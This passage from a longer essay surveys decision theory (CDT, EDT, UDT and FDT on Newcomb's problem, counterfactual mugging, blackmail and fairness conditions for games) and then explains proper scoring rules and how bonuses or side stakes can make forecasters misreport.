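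This assumes that the agent knows what it will do, as Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate. Someone who sincerely expected to pay but changed their mind in the city would pass a lie detector. To exclude that person, the driver would have to predict whether they would actually pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes as the same problem. In each, a predictor gives a benefit worth $1,000,000 to an agent it expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording is responsible, since readers picture the abandoned money in the boxes story and the desert in the hitchhiker story, and refusing to pay the driver also means cheating someone who saved your life. If the hitchhiker cares about fairness, that can be a reason to pay even under CDT, so the theories disagree only when the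 hitchhiker is selfish.

### What updateless and functional decision theory change

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, changes what an agent does with an observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the method as finding the best policy and then acting on it. Let P(s) be the agent's credence in state s before it observed anything, and U(s, π) what the policy π earns in that state. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

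Σ P(s) U(s, π),

summed over all the states. An agent that updates would use P(s | observation) instead. It isn't enough to choose policies while still updating, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes clear. After tails, the policy "pay on tails" would still be worth −$100.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a simple argument for the method. An agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, because updating and then choosing is itself a policy. The reverse isn't true. The agent that chooses policies can therefore do at least as well in any game, judged by the odds at the start. *Embedded Agency* adds the limitation that the earlier self must be able to foresee every situation, and few people have ever considered how likely they are to meet Omega.

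UDT also needs an account of how a policy relates to a prediction. On a strictly causal view, a policy adopted today can't affect what Omega predicted yesterday. An agent following FDT instead imagines that its decision procedure gives a different output, and that everything that runs or predicts the procedure changes to match.

An FDT agent uses what it observes to determine which output of its decision procedure to vary. A player who sees two full boxes asks what would follow if the procedure produced "take both" when given two full boxes. Omega would probably have foreseen that output and left one box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causality. In the standard Newcomb problem, the player observes nothing relevant before choosing, so only the different notion of causality matters.

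In another game from Yudkowsky and Soares, it is EDT that pays and FDT that refuses. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she wouldn't. The predictor explains this rule in the letter. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But if the probability of termites is t, a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000(1 − t) on average and never prevents termite damage.

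| Situation when the agent chooses | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Newcomb problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker, safe in the city | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Termite letter received | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

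### Beings that reward the opposite policy

A commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", an equally trustworthy being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. An updateless agent can't give the natural reply, that it has met Omega and has no reason to believe in No-mega, because it doesn't use the meeting to revise its odds. It has to weigh every being that might respond to the same policy.

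Suppose the player will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better when p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. The reader who first worked this out got 9/29, apparently by counting the $100 as $1,000. The verdict in Nesov's game depends on the prior, as that reader concluded. Other readers replied that for every No-mega one can imagine a being with the reverse rule. If the two are equally likely, their effects cancel out and only Omega's offer matters. That prior seems reasonable, but the case for paying depends on it.

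Schwarz makes a similar objection with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game, but people who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to expect the original problem to come up more often than Newcomb's Revenge. A commenter answered that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That is plausible about people, who need reliable partners. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so their cooperation may not require a new decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair, but they would need to defend that restriction separately.

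### Paying when the loss is certain

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, but can make mistakes. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane because the person has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it by refusing.

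Whether FDT recommends refusing blackmail depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens to do something that would cost the victim $1,000,000. If the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, refusing is the better policy as long as fewer than one in a thousand refusers are threatened by mistake. Above that rate, FDT recommends paying.

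William MacAskill's *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his example, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, because if your procedure produced "left", she would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb.

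In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski defends this verdict by judging policies by the odds stated in the problem. Someone whose policy is "left" burns with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise saves $100, so the policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one and complains that it was a bad bet. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* replies similarly about blackmail, where a near-certain loss of $1 is worse than a minute chance of losing $1,000,000.

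The analogy is incomplete because a gambler who learns the result has no decision left to make, while the person in front of the bomb can still take the right-hand box. Schwarz prefers to compare theories by how well agents do in the decisions they face, however those decisions arose, though he admits he can't prove that this test is better. Demski's test can't be proved better from neutral premises either. The two tests give different results whenever a policy affects which decisions an agent will face.

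Dai, commenting on the same post, found the bomb case ambiguous. If the predictor simulated you looking at a left box with no bomb, then seeing a bomb means she made a mistake, and UDT also recommends taking the right box. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you might be the simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. Someone who cares only about their own survival might then decide as if they were real and take the right box. UDT can't represent that preference because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai considered this a problem for applying UDT to humans, but not to an AI built without such selfish values.

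Much of the positive case for FDT rests on precommitment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to act as though you had. Schwarz accepts that binding yourself can be wise but denies that this shows an unbound person should choose the same act. A person who is truly bound carries out the plan when the time comes and no longer makes a decision. MacAskill similarly proposes to assess acts and characters separately by their effects, so refusing to pay the driver can be the right act even though the best character to have is that of someone who pays.

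*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, accepts much of this criticism but keeps the recommendations. It proposes that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. It no longer claims that the later act is rational in itself, so the hitchhiker pays out of loyalty to an earlier self. The post also objects that MacAskill's separate assessments fail in counterfactual mugging, because once the player knows that a deterministic coin landed tails, even a good character earns nothing from heads. Paying is hardest to defend in this case, since the hitchhiker at least gets to live.

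In a variant that two LessWrong readers devised independently, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Players who always pay finish $9,900 ahead on both heads and tails, while those who always refuse get nothing. A follower of CDT still refuses, because handing over the $100 has no effect on the prize. The variant shows that choosing act by act can leave an agent with less money however the coin falls. It doesn't show that the player should pay in Nesov's original game, where someone who refuses after tails is $100 better off than someone who pays.

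### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

A working calculator gives 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and the sum is the same in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as the same kind of mathematical function. If the function's output for two full boxes is "leave the $1,000", a follower of FDT who asks what would happen if it were "take both" is supposing something impossible. They say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no good theory of such suppositions.

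Schwarz thinks the difficulty may be fatal. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the procedure had a different output implies both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million. If the agent instead stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, its credences no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether the procedure's outputs in other problems would change too. If they would, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. He wonders why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

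MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes something different from ours if the foreigners read the sign as we do, but the same sums in a different notation if they read it the other way round, and nothing in the machinery settles which is right. He also notes that a predictor who goes by whether people are Scottish or English runs nothing like the player's procedure. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, although the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

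Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. That shows the task isn't hopeless, but the mathematician doesn't know which side is impossible, and an agent that understands its own procedure may know. Demski accepts that people may have no reason to take one box when the predictor knows only their nationality. He says the general difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. CDT also takes its causal structure as given, and an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, which is a problem for EDT too.

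The difficulty matters less for counterfactual mugging than for FDT as a whole. One can draw the game as a tree with a coin toss and a decision, stipulate that Omega responds to the policy, and compare the two policies by arithmetic. Neither policy is impossible. Demski uses such trees to define what UDT aims for. The difficulty returns when a particular program has to work out what would have happened if it had produced the other output, because its actual output is already a mathematical fact.

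## Whether the predictor rewards a choice or a way of thinking

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave with a million dollars, and those who take both with a thousand. One-boxers often treat this as an argument in itself and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. Two-boxers usually reply that Omega has chosen to reward irrational people. If they are right, we can't judge a decision theory by its followers' winnings in this game or others like it.

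### The taunt and the reply

Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* presents the one-boxers' argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer on average than followers of CDT, supposedly because EDT gives good advice and CDT gives bad advice. A simpler version would assume its conclusion, because its premise would be that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return, which is exactly what EDT maximizes.

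David Lewis, a two-boxer, argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he had never had a choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when he chose, so leaving the $1,000 behind would have left him with nothing. He agreed with Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that they are "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before they choose and their choice doesn't cause it.

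One might expect both sides to accept this moral. Whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could surely pay people for lacking it. Lewis found, to his regret, that one-boxers can consistently disagree. Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million exactly when it expects the player to make the choice that EDT condemns. There are three possibilities:

- EDT condemns taking one box. Then one-boxers will find the million, so EDT recommends taking one box.
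- EDT condemns taking both. Then two-boxers will find the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- EDT condemns neither. Then the predictor never leaves the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and EDT condemns taking one.

A game in which people know beforehand that the predictor will make them rich for defying evidential decision theory (EDT) can't exist, because every version of it contradicts itself. The predictor can reward them for defying EDT only by surprising them, whereas two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know beforehand who will get the money. One-boxers can therefore still think that the two-boxers' poverty shows they are wrong, while two-boxers can still deny that it shows anything, which Lewis called a standoff.

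### Paying for an option or for the reason behind it

In the 2008 post that popularized the name Omega, Yudkowsky denied that Omega rewards irrationality. He compared Omega with a being that pays only people whose brains describe their options in English and choose the last one alphabetically. Someone who picks the same option for a different reason gets nothing, and can fairly complain that no choice would have won the prize. Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. Even a player who used the alphabetical rule would get the million, because "take one box" comes after "take both boxes" in the alphabet.

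Yudkowsky also argued against a defence of CDT by the philosopher James Joyce. In Joyce's version, Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Joyce says Rachel can wish she were the type of person who refuses and still think she was right to take the money, because she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answered that people may reasonably envy someone's genes if a being pays for genes, but Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which she could have made herself. He thinks part of being rational, by definition, is never envying another person's mere choices.

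But it is disputed whether Rachel envies only Irene's choice. With the million already missing, refusing the $1,000 would have made Rachel poorer. To be as rich as Irene, she would have had to be someone whose refusal the predictor could foresee. Yudkowsky tries to make two-boxers reconsider by replacing the money with medicine for a dying daughter, with a weak serum in the clear box and perhaps a much better one in the opaque box. This makes winning feel more urgent, but a two-boxer who thinks the contents are fixed will want both serums even more. He conceded that his post wasn't a conclusive criticism of CDT.

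### The fairness condition

In their paper on functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares turn the contrast between Omega and the alphabetical being into a restriction on which games count as tests. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. They admit that this is informal. A more precise version uses the agent's policy π, including the probabilities if the agent randomizes. Let s stand for everything that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a coin toss. A payoff rule is fair if the payment has the form

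U = f(s, π).

The payment may depend on what the agent does or says, on what a predictor expects it to do or say, and on what it would do in a situation that never arises. The procedure that produced the agent's policy affects the payment only through the policy, so two agents with the same policy have the same chance of each payoff.

A prize for one-boxing passes this test if Omega predicts everyone equally well. So does a prize of $100 for saying "Snow is green". Someone who refuses to say false things won't get the $100, but two people who say the sentence get the same payment whatever they believe about snow. A prize for following CDT fails, because an agent that acts exactly like a follower of CDT, but for other reasons, gets nothing. If Omega instead paid people for *saying* "I follow causal decision theory", the rule would be fair, and a follower of FDT who cared only about money would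 say it.

The strict test requires Omega to predict everyone equally well. The game with Neal's statistical predictor fails this test, even though the predictor's only goal is to predict choices correctly. It expected one box from everybody in one group and from only a few people in the other, so two players who would both take one box could have very different chances of finding the million because of something like their brain volume. A predictor that simulates each player and makes mistakes equally often for everyone would pass. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor works, so it doesn't settle whether the game is fair in this sense.

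### Games aimed at one decision theory

In 2012 a LessWrong contributor described two games that seem to meet the condition but still defeat the theory they target, *timeless decision theory* (TDT), a predecessor of FDT that Yudkowsky set out in 2010. A TDT agent treats itself as a computation and takes into account other processes whose results correlate with its own.

In the first game, Omega offers the usual two boxes. Before the player arrived, Omega simulated a TDT agent playing the same game, and it put the million in the opaque box only if that agent took one box. A TDT player reasons that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and it takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the clear box held nearly $1,000,000, the CDT player would get almost twice as much as the TDT player.

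The second game has ten boxes, and the player may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of an agent following TDT and put $1,000,000 in the box this agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there was a tie. If an agent following TDT favors any box, Omega will put the money elsewhere. The best it can do is to pick each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money, or 0.1% if there were a thousand boxes. All the boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and agents that don't follow TDT can work this out and take it.

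In both games, Omega fills the boxes the same way for everyone, without checking which theory the real player follows, so the same choice brings the same payment. But the simulated agent's behavior is tied to the choices of only one kind of player. The first game looks quite different if Omega may also simulate a CDT agent.

| Agent that Omega simulates | Player following TDT gets | Player following CDT gets |
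|---|---|---|
| An agent following TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An agent following CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The post compares the two results in the top row. If each agent instead faces a simulation of its own kind, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a comparison of this sort for a similar game, which punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. They think the FDT agent's result should be compared with a CDT agent's result when the copy is of the CDT agent. They don't know a principled way to translate every such game from one theory to another.

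Readers of the 2012 post tried other repairs. One suggested calling a game unfair if it simulates a named decision theory, but then noted that a game can run an equivalent computation without naming the theory. Another imagined an agent that differs from the simulated one only in an irrelevant detail. If this agent decided that the simulation wasn't a copy of itself, it would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. The result therefore depends on what counts as running the same procedure, which is also an open question in FDT.

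Later work on idealized programs confirmed that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a positive result for a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs about what its actions would bring. On a provably fair problem, this program does at least as well as any given rival in the same formal setting, provided that its proof system can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. The two results are compatible because the positive one lets the strength of the proof system vary with the problem. Any one version of the program still fails on some fair problem, because it can't prove enough about where its actions lead.

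### Whether the condition favors its authors' theory

The contributor who devised the 2012 games pointed out that anyone who dismisses them as unfair is making the same complaint that defenders of CDT make about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to treat the cases differently, since Newcomb's predictor responds to the player's own choice. But their condition suits their theory, because it requires the payment to be a function of the policy, and under updateless theories the agent should choose the policy that maximizes that function. If we rank theories by average payment, an updateless agent with accurate beliefs and enough computing power will do well almost by definition. A two-boxer can accept that the games are fair in this sense and still reject the ranking, because it doesn't measure what each act achieves once Omega has filled the boxes.

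The boundary between one game and another is also unclear. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon pays people who would take both boxes in the original problem, is unfair because the payment depends on behavior in another problem. But if a random draw sends each player to either the original problem or the Revenge, and we count the whole arrangement as one game, then the demon pays for part of the player's policy within that game, so the rule is fair. With perfect predictors, a policy of taking one box in the original problem gains $999,000 there compared with taking both, and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. Taking one box is therefore the better policy if the chance of the Revenge is below 999/1,999, or slightly less than half.

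An updateless agent has no trouble with the combined game. But whether Schwarz's example is fair depended on how we described it, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss it just by appealing to the fairness condition. They also need to argue that people are more likely to meet Omega than the demon.

### Whether the players had the same opportunities

Fairness to policies doesn't guarantee that two players have the same opportunities when they choose. Wells illustrates unequal opportunities with a game called Bluecomb. It has the same boxes and prizes as Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, while Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue gets far richer despite giving up $1,000 every time, and Green stays poor even though Green chooses as well as possible.

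Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property usually find a million in front of them, and the rest usually don't. On this account, one-boxers are rich for the same reason Blue is, and a two-boxer who envies them envies their opportunities.

The analogy works against the claim that richer people must have chosen better, but a follower of EDT can point to a difference. Green knows her eye colour, so choosing one box would give her no further evidence about the million, and under EDT she should take both. A player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether their brain has the property, and their choice is evidence about it. Wells relies on the view that only causal differences matter, which followers of EDT reject.

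Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, argues that neither side can avoid this sort of reliance. He proposes that comparing people's winnings is fair only if their circumstances are alike apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. A defender of CDT takes "make a difference to" to mean "cause", so different contents in the opaque box count as unequal circumstances and make the comparison unfair. A defender of EDT takes it to mean "provide evidence about", so the contents may differ and the comparison is still fair. The argument from riches therefore works only for someone who has already rejected CDT.

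Bales defends this conclusion against a game devised by the philosophers Hare and Hedden, in which followers of CDT do even worse. Houdini predicts perfectly which of three crates a player will choose. If he predicts crate A, he puts more money in B than in A. If he predicts B, he puts more in C than in B. If he predicts C, he leaves all three empty. People who choose A receive $1,000,000. A self-aware follower of CDT rules out A because B never pays less and may pay more. They then become certain that Houdini didn't predict A. The same reasoning rules out B in favor of C, so they choose C and get nothing.

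In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that taking both boxes earned $1,000 more than taking one would have. Nobody who picks C can say anything similar, and Hare and Hedden think this breaks the deadlock. Bales replies that all three crates were empty for the people who chose C, so no other choice would have caused them to get more, and by CDT's standard they did no worse. His reply is consistent, but it means that no record of losses to such a predictor could count against CDT.

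One-boxers who follow EDT have a further problem with the argument from riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe complains that the one-boxer Erica had more money in front of her, then reminds her of an earlier round with transparent boxes. People who leave the $1,000 behind in such a round also tend to end up richer, but a player who follows EDT and can see the contents takes both boxes. If being richer shows that two-boxers are wrong in Newcomb's problem, it should also show that EDT is wrong when the boxes are transparent. A follower of FDT can accept both conclusions, so the argument fits FDT better than EDT.

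### Tests that don't depend on who gets the million

Wells designed a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and players who follow EDT still lose money. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A reliable predictor has forecast which the player will do, and controls a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the invoice and the predictor expects the player to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases, another coin toss determines whether the light is on. The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

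Suppose the predictor is perfect and a follower of EDT sees that the light is on. Paying would be evidence that the predictor expected payment, in which case the box must contain the cheque, so paying means a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free carries a one in three chance of the invoice, so the expected gain is only about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an expected loss of about $3,667. EDT therefore recommends paying the $3,000 whether the light is on or off.

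Before looking, the same person would rather take the box for free, because that plan gains $1,000 on average from the coin toss alone. But they foresee that if they look, they will pay $3,000 and lose $2,000 on average. They therefore pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, which leaves them with an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The predictor is not responsible for this gap, since it has no influence on what is in the box.

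A defender of EDT might say that followers of EDT lose only because they can't commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit in advance either, and they still do better. The reply seems right, and it makes the game a good test of EDT. But the game isn't an argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nothing the player does affects the contents of Wells's box, so the best policy is to look and then take it for free. An updateless agent would do that and earn as much as a follower of CDT.

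Newcomb's problem itself is still a good test of which disposition to have before the prediction. Yudkowsky argues that followers of EDT or CDT who could change their decision procedure would choose to imitate TDT on a large class of problems. Two-boxers can agree, because changing one's disposition early enough causes Omega to fill the box. Someone designing an agent for future games can therefore compare designs by their average winnings, even if they think two-boxing is the correct choice after the prediction. They would also have to estimate which games the agent will face. If most resembled the two games from 2012, they would have a good reason not to build an agent that follows TDT.

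## Payment for a statement or a belief

Omega can also pay an agent for what it says. In the simplest game, Omega asks for the probability of rain tomorrow and pays once the weather is known, using a scoring rule it announced in advance. The agent's answer doesn't affect the weather, and Omega doesn't try to predict the answer. CDT, EDT and FDT therefore recommend the same report. If the agent wants the highest expected payment, whether that report is honest depends only on the scoring rule.

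### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. Suppose Omega pays a dollar per point. An agent that reports r then gets 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If its credence in rain is p, its expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

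Only the last term contains r. It is zero when the report equals the credence, and any other report lowers the expected payment by (r − p)². An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from reporting 0.7, 78 cents from reporting 0.6 or 0.8, and 70 cents from reporting 1. The quadratic score is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that only the honest report maximizes the expected payment.

A linear payment looks just as sensible. Omega could pay r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't, so that the agent gets whatever probability it gave to the actual weather. The expected payment is now

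(1 − p) + (2p − 1)r,

which for a credence of 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4r. Every increase in the report raises it. Honesty brings 58 cents and a claim of certainty brings 70, so the agent should report 1. Anyone with a credence below 0.5 should report 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, grant that the linear score has intuitive appeal, but they show that it encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

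A third rule pays a dollar if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.7 expects 70 cents from any report above 0.5, so honesty is one of its best moves but not the only one. The rule is proper but not strictly proper. Asking "Will it rain?" and offering a prize for the correct answer works the same way. If the agent says yes, Omega learns only that the agent's credence in rain is at least 0.5.

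Meteorologists were the first to need such rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Forecasting tournaments still use Brier's score, often as a penalty, so lower is better.

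### What strictly proper rules have in common

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a theorem describes all of them. Let G(p) be what an agent with credence p expects to receive if it reports honestly. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by McCarthy and Leonard Savage, prove that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards everywhere, and the payments come from the straight lines that touch the graph. (The theorem covers rules with finite payments, except that a forecaster may lose an infinite amount if something happens to which they gave no chance at all.) For a yes-or-no event, the payments for a report r are

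S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens,

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r) if it doesn't,

where G′(r) is the slope of the graph at r.

To see why this works, average the two payments using the agent's credence p. The result is

G(r) + (p − r)G′(r),

which is the height, above the point p, of the line that touches the graph at r. Such a line lies below an upward-bending graph everywhere except where they touch. The agent therefore does best with the line that touches at p itself, and it gets that line by reporting p. Any other report costs it the gap between the graph and the line.

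For the quadratic score, G(p) is 1 − p(1 − p) and the gap is (r − p)². (Gneiting and Raftery at one point give this score's function as 2p(1 − p), which bends downwards. They appear to have dropped a minus sign.) Under the linear payment, each report also corresponds to a straight line, but these lines all cross at p = 0.5. On either side of that point, the highest line is one of the two steepest, which belong to the reports 0 and 1.

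The *logarithmic score*, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Both amounts are never positive, so the forecaster pays Omega unless Omega adds a fixed fee. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this rule suits someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The quadratic score pays almost the same for reports of 0.01 and 0.0001, whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the logarithmic score charges about 4.6 for the first report, 9.2 for the second, and an infinite amount for a report of 0.

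### Caution and effort

These results assume an agent that cares only about its average payment. An agent that dislikes risk may do better by hedging. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an investor who asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed and pays $100 times the quadratic score. If the analyst's credence is 0.75, an honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 earns $75 either way, which a cautious enough analyst prefers.

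Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, under which a person's dislike of a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Under this assumption, anyone who would accept $25 in place of an even chance of $100 would rather report 0.5 than 0.75. A milder dislike of risk still moves the best report part of the way towards 0.5.

If Omega knows how the agent values money, it can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. If it doesn't know, it can offer a chance at a fixed prize instead of a sum of money. A score of 0.79 then gives the agent a 79% chance of winning, and the agent maximises its overall chance by reporting honestly, however much it dislikes risk. Liu and Saona cite a result by Nicolas Lambert that some randomness of this kind is generally necessary. Payments that depend only on the report and the outcome can't elicit exact probabilities from agents with every attitude to risk.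 They can generally reveal only whether the event is more likely than not.

An honest report is also of little use if the agent hasn't tried to learn anything. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 and could buy a weather bulletin that would move it to 0.7 or 0.3. Under the quadratic score, the bulletin raises its expected payment from 75 cents to 79, so it would pay at most 4 cents for the bulletin. Under the rule that pays a dollar when the likelier outcome occurs, the expected payment rises from 50 cents to 70, so it would pay up to 20 cents. Liu and Saona report that when payments have fixed limits and the agent is indifferent to risk, the strongest incentive to learn comes from a rule of this second type, which pays the same for every report on one side of the agent's starting credence. But that rule gives an agent no reason to report 0.7 instead of 0.9, so someone who wants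 both research and exact probabilities has to compromise.

### A bonus for claiming certainty

A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if Omega multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds the same sum to all of them. Other changes that look harmless can make the rule improper. For example, meteorologists often measure skill by comparing a forecast's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these skill scores are generally improper even if the original score was proper, although the benefit of hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

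Suppose Omega pays the quadratic score and adds a bonus of b dollars for a report of exactly 1, whether or not it rains. For an agent with credence p in rain, reporting 1 instead of p costs (1 − p)² dollars in expected score. An agent with a credence of 0.7 loses 9 cents, so it will claim certainty whenever b exceeds 0.09. A bonus of 20 cents changes the report of anyone whose credence is between about 0.55 and 1, and a bonus of more than a dollar leads even someone who is certain it will stay dry to report that rain is certain.

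The form of the bonus affects how much a listener can learn from the reports. If Omega instead pays b times r, so that the bonus grows with the report, the best report is p + b/2, capped at 1. With b at 0.2, an agent whose credence is 0.7 reports 0.8. That report isn't honest, but a listener who knows the rule can subtract 0.1 to recover the credence. With the lump sum, agents whose credences are 0.6 and 0.99 both report 1, so the listener can't tell them apart.

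A forecaster may also have a stake in her report beyond what the scoring rule pays. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain seems unlikely and otherwise hire a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Her earnings from a report are the mayor's payment plus whatever she gains from the mayor's decision, and this total must be strictly proper if she is to have no reason to lie. If the mayor knows the size of the kickback, the mayor can subtract it from the payment whenever the forecast leads to hiring the hall.

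If the mayor doesn't know the forecaster's stake in the decision, she can only limit the damage. Suppose she hires the hall whenever the forecast is above 0.5. A forecaster with a credence of 0.45 can get the ceremony moved by reporting slightly more than 0.5. Under the quadratic score, this lowers the forecaster's expected payment by little more than a quarter of a cent for every dollar at stake, so even a tiny kickback makes it worthwhile. Boutilier suggests a rule that penalizes misreports most heavily near the point where the decision changes. This helps because a forecaster whose credence is far from that point already loses a lot by misreporting enough to cross it, and a misreport that doesn't cross it brings no kickback.

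Under the logarithmic score, no finite bonus is large enough to make an uncertain agent report 1. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks there is a 30% chance of no rain, in which case a report of 1 loses an infinite amount. But if the bonus also goes to anyone who reports at least 0.999, the agent can misreport and lower its expected score by only about 1.46 points, so a bonus of 1.5 is enough to make misreporting worthwhile. Also, only a thought experiment can enforce an infinite penalty. A real forecaster can lose only a limited amount, so some finite bonus makes a claim of certainty worthwhile.

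### The bonus as a Newcomb problem

A constructed example combines this bonus with Newcomb's problem. Before asking about the rain, Omega predicts whether the agent will report 1. If it predicts a 1, it puts the bonus of b dollars in a sealed envelope. Otherwise it leaves the envelope empty. The agent then reports, keeps the envelope whatever it reports, and receives the quadratic score once the weather is known. Let q be Omega's accuracy.

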